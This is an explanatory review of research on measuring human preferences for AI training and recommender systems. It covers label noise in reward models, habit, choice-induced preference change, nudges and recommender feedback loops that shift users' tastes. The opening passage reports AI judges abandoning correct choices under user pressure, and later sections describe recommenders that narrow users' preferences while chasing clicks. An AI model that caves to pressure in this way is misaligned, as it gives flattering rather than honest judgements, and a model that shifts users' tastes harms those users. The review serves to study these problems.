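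Developers could use AI models as judges instead, but those have similar problems. Wu told fifteen models, in a friendly tone, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost never went along with it, and the other six did so in 4% to 33% of trials. Much of this resistance depended on the models being able to reread their own reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1's first answer was only a letter, the share of swaps it accepted rose from 1.5% to 52%. Simple pressure was even more effective, and the typical model gave in 91% of the time when the experimenter described its choice correctly but called the other response much better. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may behave differently.

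Wu then measured how much bad labels harm reward models. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons published by Anthropic, each with a preferred and a rejected response, swapped the labels on a random share of them, and trained reward models on the result. Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, which is how often they give the higher score to the response that annotators preferred in a separate, unaltered test set. For the smaller of two models, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped, by 4.5 points at 30%, and by 17.4 points at 50%, which brought it down to the level of guessing.

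The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for a larger one. The earlier Bradley–Terry example, with answer A picked three times out of four and a reward gap of 1.1, shows how the gap can shrink while accuracy stays the same. If 30% of the labels flip at random, A wins 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of the time, and the gap drops by nearly two thirds, to 0.4. Accuracy on this pair is unchanged because A still scores higher.

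To see whether this affects a model's output, Wu had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and scored the winners with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the winners were no better than responses picked at random, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it got more responses to choose from, because it was favouring longer responses. A developer watching those scores would have thought the selection was working.

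Errors were most harmful in close comparisons. Swapping the 30% of labels with the smallest gap between options nearly eliminated the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gap left most of it intact. The first swap probably overstates the harm real annotators would do, since they might be almost guessing on close pairs but would not get every one backwards.

### Random errors and errors that lean one way

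A statistician could reply that inconsistent answers are an old problem with known remedies. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as the strongest version of the standard view. Developers can extend the Bradley–Terry model with an error rate for each annotator and an adjustment for each item. In the example above, a developer who knows that 30% of labels flipped can recover the original proportion:

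(0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 2 × 0.30) = 0.75

Averaging over many annotators cancels random mistakes even without a correction. Wu cites earlier work in which reward models still worked when up to 30% or 40% of labels were randomly flipped.

All of this depends on the errors being random, and the errors with the two kinds of bet were not. Lichtenstein and Slovic's first group chose the safe bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only 12% of the time. Asking another ten thousand students would make both percentages more precise without bringing them closer together. A richer model could include a term for the type of question and fit both results, but the developer couldn't use it to determine which result is the preference. A developer who had collected only prices would not know that the two results disagreed.

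It is harder to establish whether ratings of AI systems lean in this way. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. It contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to make the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, an annotator's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. The average scores show whether those differences cancel out.

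| Request | Annotators more than 30 points apart | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| How to override a reactor's safety controls | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

For the app, more than a fifth of annotators changed their scores drastically, but about as much in one direction as in the other, so averaging roughly cancels the changes. For the reactor, averaging leaves a difference of 15 points, and one annotator scored the first wording 100 and the second 0. The noise-model reply therefore seems right about the app but wrong about the reactor, although there are only three pairs. A single researcher also decided which prompts were equivalent. Some annotators may have thought the two reactor prompts were different requests, because the first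 mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions maximising power output.

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim more broadly that inconsistent annotators are systematically more lenient about harm. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's scores. The half of annotators with lower ratios, whom they count as more consistent, scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

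This ratio compares scores for different prompts, so it doesn't measure whether people would give the same prompt the same score again. Someone who gives 10 to a question about how schools store grades and 90 to a request for a child's home address counts as inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores next year, while someone who gives 80 to everything about privacy counts as consistent. The lenient annotators may simply have been judging case by case. In the researchers' statistical model, the ratio varied over four times as much between themes as between annotators, as one would expect if some themes contain a wider mix of prompts.

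The 18.6% seems to be the sum of two results. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether a prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would then change the verdict for about 11% of prompts. Some of those verdicts would flip with any change of annotators, because prompts that score near 50 can easily go either way in a vote of five.

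Ghafouri and colleagues have another argument against relying on noise models, which holds even if the lean towards leniency turns out to be an artefact. A single error rate does not distinguish answers with no opinion behind them, which should be dropped or given less weight, from answers that depend on the wording, which require a better question.

Developers can sometimes turn a systematic bias into random error by changing how they collect the data. Social security numbers differ from person to person, so they raised some students' prices and lowered others'. A shop that shows everyone the same suggested price shifts them all in one direction. Similarly, if annotators tend to pick the response on the left, shuffling the positions cancels out that tendency on average. Wording is harder to vary, because someone has to write several versions of each prompt and pay people to rate them all.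 If the versions then get different scores, as the reactor prompts did, the developer still has to decide which wording to rely on.

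## How habit, choice and nudges change what people want

What people do affects what they want, and habit is the simplest case. Researchers would therefore get different answers over time even if they could measure preferences without error and word every question neutrally.

### The habit stock

Suppose past viewing leaves Hanna with a stock of habit, S, and an hour of clips is worth 2 + 0.5S to her. In each period the stock halves and then grows by the number of hours she watches. She starts with no habit, so an hour is worth 2. If she watches four hours in the first period, S rises to 4 and an hour is then worth 4. If she watches nothing in the next period, S falls to 2 and an hour is worth 3. If she instead watches four hours every period, S climbs towards 8 and the value of an hour climbs towards 6.

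Suppose an hour's walk is always worth 3 to her. At first she prefers the walk to the clips. After four hours of viewing she prefers the clips, and after a period without them she is indifferent between the two. Her ranking has changed twice, although she has learned nothing new and is asked the same question each time.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested a model of this kind on about 2,000 American adults in 2020. An app recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from this use over three weeks. The paid group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the unpaid group, a reduction of 39%. After the payments stopped, the difference was still 19 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 12 minutes in the three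 weeks after that. At that rate, the difference would halve roughly every month. Ordinary drift can't explain it, because the unpaid group is the inaction baseline.

The participants correctly predicted that they would use the apps less even after the payments ended, but they hardly acted on this understanding of their habit. The researchers had announced the payments three weeks in advance, and someone who plans ahead should start cutting down immediately, because a weaker habit makes the money easier to earn. The participants' response in those three weeks was only about 12% of what the model implies for people who plan ahead, and may have been zero.

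Separately, the researchers gave some participants an optional tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Of these participants, 78% set limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept them to the end of the experiment. Access to the tool cut use by 22 minutes a day. People who limit tomorrow's use apparently expect to want more of it than they now think they should have. The model represents this as a temptation that makes using the phone more appealing when the person picks it up, but not when they plan.

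Allcott and colleagues estimate that without such self-control problems people would use the apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, a 31% reduction. This is more than the 22 minutes because using the apps out of temptation also strengthens the habit, which makes later use more attractive. The 48-minute estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including that the habit fades at a constant rate. The participants were also volunteers at the start of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits.

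A stronger habit can be good or bad for a person. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, that habit can reflect learning or an investment that benefits the user. But the model also allows the stock to lower well-being directly while raising the value of the next hour, so that someone wants the clips more and is worse off. In the experiment, the people paid to cut down reported slightly higher well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not clearly change.

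### Whether tastes change at all

One could argue that Hanna's tastes never changed, because the formula 2 + 0.5S stayed the same and only S changed. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, make this argument about all lasting or widespread changes in behaviour. They propose that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, and that economists should look instead for changes in incomes and prices, including implicit prices.

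Stigler and Becker's main example is a person who likes good music more the more they hear. In their account, the person wants musical appreciation and produces it from listening time and skill. Listening builds the skill, which they treat as a kind of capital, so the next hour of listening produces more appreciation. The person consumes more appreciation because it now takes less time to produce, although they care about it no more than before.

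With heroin, the capital shrinks. The user wants euphoria, and past use reduces how much a dose produces. Suppose a dose first gives 10 units of euphoria and later only 5. A user who settles for 8 units goes from 1 dose to 1.6. Heroin use rises and euphoria falls, but the user's taste for euphoria does not change.

Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask economists to judge it by how useful its explanations are. But nobody can observe the capital. If Hanna loses interest in clips next year, an economist can infer that her capital for clips has fallen, or that her capital for something else has risen, and nothing she does could rule out such an explanation. Gene Callahan complained in Mises Daily in 2001 that the two economists had managed to "define changes in taste out of existence".

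Particular versions of the theory can fail, however. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy later developed a model in which people have stable tastes and fully foresee how today's consumption will affect tomorrow's demand. That model implies that the phone users would cut back early, which they mostly didn't do. Defenders of the theory can drop the foresight and keep the stable tastes, but then the theory no longer implies that people's habits are the ones they would have chosen.

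Much of the remaining dispute is about how to describe the options. Hanna's ranking changed if the option is "an hour of clips", but stayed fixed if it is "an hour of clips for someone with a habit stock of 4". A click log contains only the first kind of description, so a developer who fits a model to it will find a preference that drifts, whichever description an economist would choose.

### Exposure, conditioning and adaptation

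The habit model covers how much of one thing a person wants. Developers of recommender systems also need to know how seeing one item affects a person's taste for others. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, translated three effects from psychology into equations for this purpose:

- Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar.
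- Operant conditioning, in their version, makes people like an item more if it was better than they expected and less if it was worse.
- Hedonic adaptation is the return of people's satisfaction to a baseline after a change.

The equations describe a person's preferences as a list of numbers, p, and an item's features as another list, v. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the person's predicted rating of the item, apart from some random noise. Suppose the two features are depth and shock, and Hanna's p is (0.8, 0.2). A long report is (1, 0) and a clip is (0, 1), so, ignoring the noise, she rates the report 0.8 and the clip 0.2. Each equation gives the change in p after she sees an item. The number γ sets how fast p changes and is 0.1 in these examples.

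| Effect | Change in p | Hanna's rating of the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | γ(v − p) | Rises from 0.20 to 0.28 after one clip |
| Conditioning, item better than expected | γk(v − p) | Rises from 0.20 to 0.22 if she expected 0 |
| Conditioning, item worse than expected | γk(−v − p) | Falls from 0.20 to 0.17 if she expected 0.5 |
| Hedonic adaptation | γ(b − p) | Falls from 0.53 to 0.49 if her baseline is 0.20 |

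In the conditioning equations, k is the size of the surprise, calculated as the arctangent of the gap between her rating and the rating she expected. Her expected rating is an average of her past ratings, with the most weight on recent ones. In the last equation, b is her baseline list of preferences, which here is the list she started with.

Under mere exposure, Hanna's rating of the report falls as her rating of the clip rises, because the equation moves her whole list of ratings towards whatever she sees. After five clips she rates the clip 0.53 and the report 0.47, so her ranking has reversed. The result is the same whether or not she enjoyed the clips. Adaptation pulls her back towards her old ranking, whatever she sees next.

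The evidence for the three effects is uneven. More than 200 studies have examined mere exposure, many using meaningless stimuli such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. In an experiment closer to advertising, people saw pictures of invented products, and each extra showing raised their ratings of the products' proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03. Most research on conditioning is about how animals behave, so applying it to preferences requires an extra assumption.

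For adaptation, Curmei and colleagues cite experiments in which people's enjoyment of a song fell 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and a minute of listening, and their enjoyment of a painting fell about 12 points over three short viewings. These results look more like boredom with a particular item than a return to a baseline taste. They are also the opposite of mere exposure, in which repetition increases liking. A developer would need to know which effect dominates for which kind of content and over what period, and can't work that out from the equations.

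Simulations can at least expose implausible equations. When the researchers simulated a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating, conditioning made the user's enthusiasm build up, turn into boredom and start again with something else. They knew of no psychological evidence for such cycles. They present the equations as candidates to test on data from real platforms, which they did not do.

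### Liking something because one chose it

Recommender systems and RLHF both learn from people's choices, so it would matter if choosing changed what people prefer. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced an experiment to test this. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. On average, they rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about having turned down something with good points (cognitive dissonance), and relieve the discomfort by talking themselves into their choice.

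Researchers took more than fifty years to notice a serious flaw. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen proved that the design produces this result even if nobody's preferences change, as long as ratings are imperfect and people tend to choose what they like.

Suppose Hanna's true liking is 6.5 for poster A and 7.5 for poster B, but she happens to rate both 7. She then chooses between them and rates them again, and her second ratings are accurate on average. If she chose B, the chosen poster's rating rises by half a point and the rejected one's falls by half a point, a "spread" of 1. If she chose A, the spread is −1. Since she likes B more, she chooses it perhaps 80% of the time, and the average spread is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An experimenter would conclude that choosing had changed her preferences, although they were fixed throughout.

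*When Flexibility Is Stable* defends the older results by pointing out that the artefact gets smaller as choices become more random. If Hanna chose by tossing a coin, the average spread would be zero. But about three quarters of people in these experiments pick the item they initially placed higher, so their choices aren't random.

To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen had students rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the two they had ranked seventh and ninth the first time. Half the students chose before the second ranking and half chose after it. In the second group, the choice could not have changed either ranking, because the students had not yet made it and didn't know it was coming.

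| Experiment | Spread when choosing before the second ranking | Spread when choosing after it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 students, twelve choices, one poster as a prize | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| 100 students, two choices, promised the chosen poster | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

The right-hand column is entirely artefact and makes up most of the effect in the first experiment and about half in the second. The difference between the columns is the best estimate of what choosing does. That difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero in the first experiment and of borderline significance in the second.

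Other old findings came into doubt too. Studies had found a larger spread after difficult choices than after easy ones, which seemed to confirm the dissonance theory. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and found the same pattern. Easy choices add little information to the first ratings, so they produce hardly any artefact. The same problem affects studies that found a spread in people with amnesia, which had suggested that a choice can change people's preferences even if they don't remember making it.

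Later experiments removed the flaw. Some copied Chen and Risen's comparison. In another, researchers told participants they were choosing between two holiday destinations shown on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed nonsense letters, so the choices could not reveal any existing preference. People still came to like the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not those a computer had chosen for them.

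Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected results and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the traditional design. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40. They saw no sign that unpublished failures explained it. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences, but by less than psychologists used to think. It is much less clear how long the change lasts. One team retested people after three years, but Izuma and Murayama doubt that its control condition was adequate after that long.

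The effect of choice on preferences also has limits. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) tested for it using lotteries with real money at stake. They first paired each target lottery at random with either a plainly better one, so that participants would reject the target, or a plainly worse one, so that they would choose it. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery that was a reasonable alternative. Over eight such pairs, people who had previously chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for people who had rejected them.

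The analysis included 586 people, so this is good evidence that merely picking a lottery doesn't make it more attractive. The finding is compatible with the other results because the first choices were too obvious to cause any regret, and under dissonance theory preferences should change only after a choice with drawbacks. People also know exactly what a lottery offers, whereas they have more room to reinterpret a poster or a holiday. News items and chatbot answers are probably more like posters in this respect.

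### Wanting less because less is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed how people's preferences change when an option is out of reach. The title comes from a fable in which a fox can't get at some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes a belief about the grapes, but Elster was mostly interested in people who stop wanting what they can't have. He called the results adaptive preferences.

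He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, because adaptive preferences form without the person intending it or noticing. He also distinguished it from learning. Someone who prefers the country while living there, and the city after moving to it, could be adapting or learning. If they move back and prefer the country again, they were probably adapting to wherever they lived. If they still prefer the city after moving back, their preference is better informed than it was, because they have tried both.

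Suppose Hanna's feed stops showing her long reports, and a year later she says in a survey that she doesn't miss them. Her satisfaction scores might be higher than before. Elster raised the same problem for utilitarians, who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. A society could do well on that measure by offering people so little that they stop wanting more.

Bringing the reports back would help distinguish adaptation from learning, as in Elster's example of the city and the country. It would not distinguish adaptation from habit or mere exposure, since those could also fade once Hanna saw fewer clips. A better experiment would show two groups of readers the same clips, telling one group that the reports have gone for good and the other that they will return next month. Habit and exposure should affect both groups equally. If the first group loses more interest in the reports,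 this is probably because they believe they can't have them.

### What remains after a nudge ends

A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any options or significantly changing the financial incentives. Moving clips to the top of Hanna's screen is one example. If she goes back to reports as soon as the old screen returns, the nudge changed her behaviour but created no lasting preference. Studies that follow people after a nudge ends are therefore more informative than those that stop while it is in place.

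The effects of many nudges fade. In *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) reviewed messages that compare people with their peers. These messages increased charitable giving, saving, tax compliance and voting, but the effects did not last once the messages stopped. Reductions in water use did last, as did reductions in energy use from letters that compare a household's consumption with its neighbours'. In two earlier experiments with the energy letters, most of the initial reduction in energy use remained two years after the last letter.

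Brandon and colleagues used data from 38 experiments and nearly 140,000 people who moved house to test whether the letters had changed the residents. The letters stopped when a resident moved out, and the next resident had never received one. Before the move, homes that got the letters used 2.1% less electricity than homes that didn't. Afterwards, 52% of that saving remained. The researchers attribute this to things the first resident had installed, such as efficient light bulbs and draught-proofing, which could keep saving electricity whether or not anyone's preferences had changed.

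This calculation assumes that the letters did not affect who moved in or out, which seems reasonable for a saving of 2%. It also assumes that people who moved left their home improvements behind. If some took their light bulbs with them, the share due to equipment is even larger.

Brandon and colleagues attribute the other 48% to residents' habits or skills. But those residents were still receiving letters until they moved, so some of this saving may have been a response to the latest letter and would have faded without another. The share they attribute to habits or skills was larger in rented homes, where tenants have less reason to install anything, and in homes that started out using more than their neighbours.

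*How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?* (Mehic, 2026) combined 42 publications on nudges for environmentally friendly behaviour. The effects generally shrank over time but were still statistically significant up to 60 days after the intervention. After that, the results varied more and more. According to earlier research cited in Behavioral Scientist's *Are Repeat Nudges Effective?*, lasting change requires a change in people's beliefs, their habits or the future cost of the behaviour. Many nudges change only the order or appearance of the options, so the shrinking effects fit this view.

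Even when an effect lasts and comes from the person, consumption data can't show that the person's preferences have changed. Someone who keeps the heating low a year after the last letter may care more about saving energy, may have got used to a cooler house, or may never have touched the thermostat again.

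## How recommendations and tastes feed back on each other

Exposure and habit would change people's tastes even if everyone got the same feed. But a recommender system adapts each person's feed to their tastes, so a change in taste affects what they see next, which in turn affects their tastes. Few people outside the platforms can follow this loop for years, so researchers often study it with mathematical models. Their conclusions differ considerably, mainly because the models assume different rules for how tastes change.

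### Two topics

Suppose the feed covers two topics, A and B. Let x be Hanna's taste for A on a scale from 0 to 1, so that her taste for B is 1 − x, and let s be the share of A in the feed. The system shows more of what she seems to like, and at each step her taste moves a tenth of the way towards what it shows:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1(s(t) − x(t))

This is Curmei and colleagues' mere-exposure equation, applied to two topics. If Hanna starts at 0.55, how her tastes change depends on how strongly the system favours the topic she prefers.

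| How the system sets the share of A | First share of A | Taste after 10 steps | Taste in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always half | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| In proportion to taste | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| In proportion to the square of taste | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Only the favourite | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1 |

In the last row, the distance between her taste and 1 starts at 0.45 and shrinks by 10% at each step. After ten steps it is 0.45 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.16, which puts her taste at 0.84.

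None of this requires the system to plan ahead. If Hanna's chance of clicking on a topic equals her taste for it, that chance is 55% for A and 45% for B, so a system that maximises only the chance of the next click will show A. Ten steps later, her chance of clicking on A is 84%, although choosing A required only information about which topic she liked slightly more. Some researchers have proposed making recommender systems short-sighted to remove the incentive to manipulate people, but *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) points out that even short-sighted systems can cause systematic, undesirable shifts.

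Showing topics in proportion to a user's taste keeps that taste stable only if the feed matches it exactly at every step. Suppose the system shows one item at a time and picks topic A with probability x, her current taste for A, and otherwise picks B. Each item then moves her taste slightly up or down. These moves are zero on average, but if she starts at 0.55, nothing brings her back there after a chance run of one topic. Of 100 users who start at 0.55, about 55 will eventually want only A and the other 45 only B. Their average taste will still be about 0.55, so a platform that looked only at averages would see no drift.

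### Interest that keeps growing

In the two-topic example, taste can't go above 1. In the simulations in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a user's interest in an item can be any number, and the chance of a click is 1 / (1 + e^−interest). Typically, a click raises interest by a small fixed step and ignoring the item lowers it by the same step. At an interest of 2, the user clicks 88% of the time, so interest rises much more often than it falls. Jiang and colleagues call the loop degenerate if interest moves arbitrarily far from where it began.

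In one simulation, five recommenders each chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. Four of them soon narrowed the user's feed to five items, which also became the user's strongest interests. The fifth chose at random, which slowed the drift in the user's interests but did not stop it. A little randomness can even speed up the drift in this model, because a recommender with perfect information about current interests tends to stick with the first favourites, while one that makes occasional errors may find items that the user gets hooked on faster.

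Showing each item only a limited number of times can stop the drift, but this requires a steady supply of new items. When the pool grew in proportion to time, interests stopped growing without limit under random selection and two standard learning algorithms, but they kept growing under the recommender that always showed the current favourites. The remedy also depends on items being unrelated, so that watching one clip has no effect on interest in the next. If Hanna is developing a taste for clips in general, new clips won't help, and the system would have to keep finding new kinds of content.

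The simulation also contains a form of satiation that Jiang and colleagues don't discuss. They drew the step for each item at random between −0.01 and 0.01. Where the step is negative, a click lowers interest, so strong interest leads to many clicks and then fades. Interest in these items, roughly half of the total, keeps returning towards zero, so it doesn't follow that interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity, as Jiang and colleagues state.

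In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) dropped the assumption that items are unrelated. Their recommender gives each user and each item a list of features and calculates a score from the two, so a reaction to one item changes the predictions for similar items. They asked whether the loop has a stable fixed point, a state in which nothing changes and to which the loop returns after a small disturbance. If the items are varied enough, the only fixed point is the state in which the user has no preferences. That state is unstable, and any initial leaning gets stronger at every step.

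This happens because users in the model always like high-scoring items more than the system predicts. When the system predicts a 73% chance that a moderately sensitive user will like an item, the true chance is 85%. The system raises its estimate, the user comes to like the item even more, and the estimate is too low again. But the gap shrinks quickly. At a prediction of 88%, the true chance is 88.6%, and at 95% the difference is about 0.002 percentage points. A loop can therefore almost stop changing even if it has no stable fixed point. Kalimeris and colleagues leave the speed of growth open.

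The result is also almost an assumption of the model, which defines a user's true liking as the system's prediction plus a boost. Users therefore have no taste independent of the prediction. If the system started with a wrong estimate of Hanna's tastes, her tastes would come to match that estimate.

More randomness makes the feed less concentrated in these simulations, and updating the system's estimate of the user more slowly delays the narrowing. Neither removes the amplification, because the proof holds however fast the system learns. Even when one type of content made up only 0.1% of the items, users who initially leaned towards it saw more and more of it. Stopping this would take a deliberate intervention, such as ranking that content lower for people who already see a lot of it.

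### Tastes that line up with the feed

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a user's taste as a direction, which can turn but not grow. Each item is also a direction, and the user's rating of it is the cosine of the angle between the two. Ratings range from −1, when the item and the taste point in opposite directions, to 1, when they match perfectly. When the user sees an item, her taste turns towards it if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it.

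If the system keeps showing the same item, each showing divides the tangent of the angle by 1 + η, where η is the user's sensitivity. Suppose η is 0.1 and Hanna rates a clip 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. After ten showings she rates it 0.83, and after twenty, 0.97.

A recommender can therefore get excellent ratings while learning almost nothing about its users, so high ratings would be poor evidence that it had learned their tastes. It only has to find something each person doesn't dislike and keep showing it. Choosing the best available match achieves high ratings sooner, but the long-run average rating is the same.

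Dean and Morgenstern describe people moving towards whichever item the system picked for them. They distinguish this from polarisation, in which a whole population moves to two opposite poles. If a thousand users each get the nearest of five items, their thousand tastes shrink to five, which they call "mode collapse". *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) proves a similar result for content creators who never change their position. If the recommender always picks the nearest creator, each user stays with the same creator and moves steadily closer in a straight line.

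To keep a recommender from changing people's tastes, Dean and Morgenstern choose at random among several items, with probabilities that make the items' pulls on the user cancel out. Always showing the closest match doesn't work, because the user's taste still moves towards it. Suppose tastes and items are described by two features, and Hanna's taste lies midway between two items that she rates 0.87 each. Showing them equally often keeps her taste roughly where it is. But in this model, an even mix of very different items can polarise someone. If the two items are further apart and Hanna rates each only 0.64, the even mix is unstable, and any small lean towards one item makes her like it more and the other less, until she likes one and dislikes the other.

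The method also requires the user's sensitivity to decline over time, or her taste will keep fluctuating. It requires knowledge of her initial taste too, but the system can only measure this by showing her items, which changes her taste. Dean and Morgenstern show that her initial taste can in principle be recovered from exact ratings if the recommendations are suitably varied, but they leave noisy ratings to future work.

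### Anchors and outside influences

People are also influenced by their upbringing, friends and other sources of news. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) accounts for these influences by making a user's next opinion a weighted average of her initial opinion, her current opinion and the position of the latest article. Opinions range from −1 to 1, and every article is at either −1 or 1. She is more likely to click on articles that agree with her, but every headline affects her equally, whether or not she clicks. Any one-sided shift therefore comes from the recommendations, not from selective reading.

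The recommender counts clicks and usually shows whichever side has had the higher click rate. Suppose Hanna starts at 0.1, which corresponds to 0.55 on the earlier scale, and gives equal weight to her initial opinion and the latest article. Once the system has settled on the positive side, the model gives these long-run averages:

| Share of articles from the other side | Hanna's opinion | Click rate |
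|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 | 77.5% |
| 20% | 0.35 | 60.5% |
| 45% | 0.10 | 50.5% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 50.0% |

The anchor keeps the user's opinion from reaching 1 even when she sees only one side. Randomness in the recommendations reduces the drift further, but the platform gets fewer clicks. Keeping her opinion at 0.1 removes nearly all the gain from personalisation. A perfectly balanced feed also moves her opinion, towards the middle.

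Friends can help keep a person's tastes stable, but they can also pass on the feed's influence. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) models a social network in which users influence each other, their opinions on different topics are linked, and each person has fixed inner beliefs. Without a recommender, the network settles into a stable state.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, consider users who notice the drift and click less. Whenever a user's opinion is too far from where it started, she reduces her chance of clicking by a fixed proportion. Recommendations affect her directly only if she clicks, unlike in Rossi and colleagues' model. If the platform keeps recommending content that is far enough from her original view, her clicking eventually falls to zero, partly because the rule never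 raises her chance of clicking again.

An example based on their formulas shows how much clicking less helps. Everyone in a large network starts with an opinion of −1, and the platform always recommends content at 1. When people click, their next opinion is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.4 on their original opinion, 0.1 on their friends' opinions and 0.5 on the recommendation. Hanna's friends always click and end up at 0.11. If she keeps clicking 90% of the time, she ends up at about 0.02 on average. If she gradually stops clicking, she ends up at −0.78. She doesn't return to −1 because she still listens to her friends, who are still using the platform.

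If she quits, she also loses whatever she enjoyed. In this example she cares about two things, the content and staying close to her original opinion, and she is better off cutting back only if the content gets less than about 47% of the weight. She would also need to remember her original opinion accurately, because if she judged the feed by her current tastes, she might never notice that her opinion had changed.

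### Diversity under repeated retraining

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* uses purchase and listening records to build a more realistic simulation. It runs eight recommendation algorithms for two simulated years, retrains them every month, and varies how often users follow the recommendations instead of choosing for themselves. In the Last.fm music simulations, users who relied more on recommendations ended with more varied consumption. But within each simulation, each person's consumption became less varied over time, on average, whatever the level of reliance.

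It fell even when users ignored all the recommendations, so recommendations can't be the only cause. These users chose from a list in which 40% of the items came from their own most frequent past choices, 40% came from what was popular overall, and only 20% were new to them. Choosing from such a list creates a feedback loop even without recommendations.

The measure may also exaggerate the decline. It is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person has bought every item in their history equally often and approaches 1 when one item dominates. For example, a shopper with fixed tastes might buy coffee half the time and divide the rest equally among ten other products. The coefficient would be 0 after one coffee and one other purchase, but 0.41 after ten coffees and one of each other product. If the histories accumulate over the simulation, as the definition suggests, some of the apparent narrowing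 would occur without any change in taste.

The effects on the whole population varied more. With one algorithm on the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for all purchases combined was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. On Last.fm the differences were much smaller. More randomness or variety in one person's feed doesn't guarantee more variety overall, because many people may start buying the same popular products.

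### How much depends on the assumed rule

Reversing one sign in the two-topic example removes the drift. Suppose Hanna gets bored, so that her taste moves a tenth of the way away from what she sees:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.1(s(t) − x(t))

The system still shows only her favourite. Her taste for A falls from 0.55 to 0.505 and then to 0.456, which makes B her favourite, so the system switches to showing B. Her taste for A then stays between 0.45 and 0.55. The same recommender raised it to 0.84 in ten steps under the original rule.

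Jiang and colleagues make the same point in an appendix. If each showing raises Hanna's interest by 10%, her interest is 2.6 times as high after ten showings and never stops growing. If each showing instead removes 10% of her interest and adds a fixed amount, her interest settles at a constant level. Models can also differ on the effect of a single showing. When Hanna sees something she dislikes, the mere-exposure rule predicts that she will like it more, while Dean and Morgenstern's predicts less.

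Curmei and colleagues consider it a warning sign when a model predicts that people will end up consuming almost only one type of content, because this is unlikely to match real behaviour. That counts against the simplest versions of several of these models, including the two-topic example. It doesn't rule out a smaller drift limited by boredom or outside influences.

Most of these models also assume that people see only what the recommender shows them. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West) describes conflicting evidence on this. Automated programs that blindly follow recommendations are shown increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content, but studies of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content in other ways, such as through other websites. Other sources can limit the drift. If Hanna's feed shows only A but provides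 just 40% of what she sees, and the rest keeps its original mix of 55% A, her taste for A settles at 0.73 instead of 1.

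## What experiments on live platforms have found

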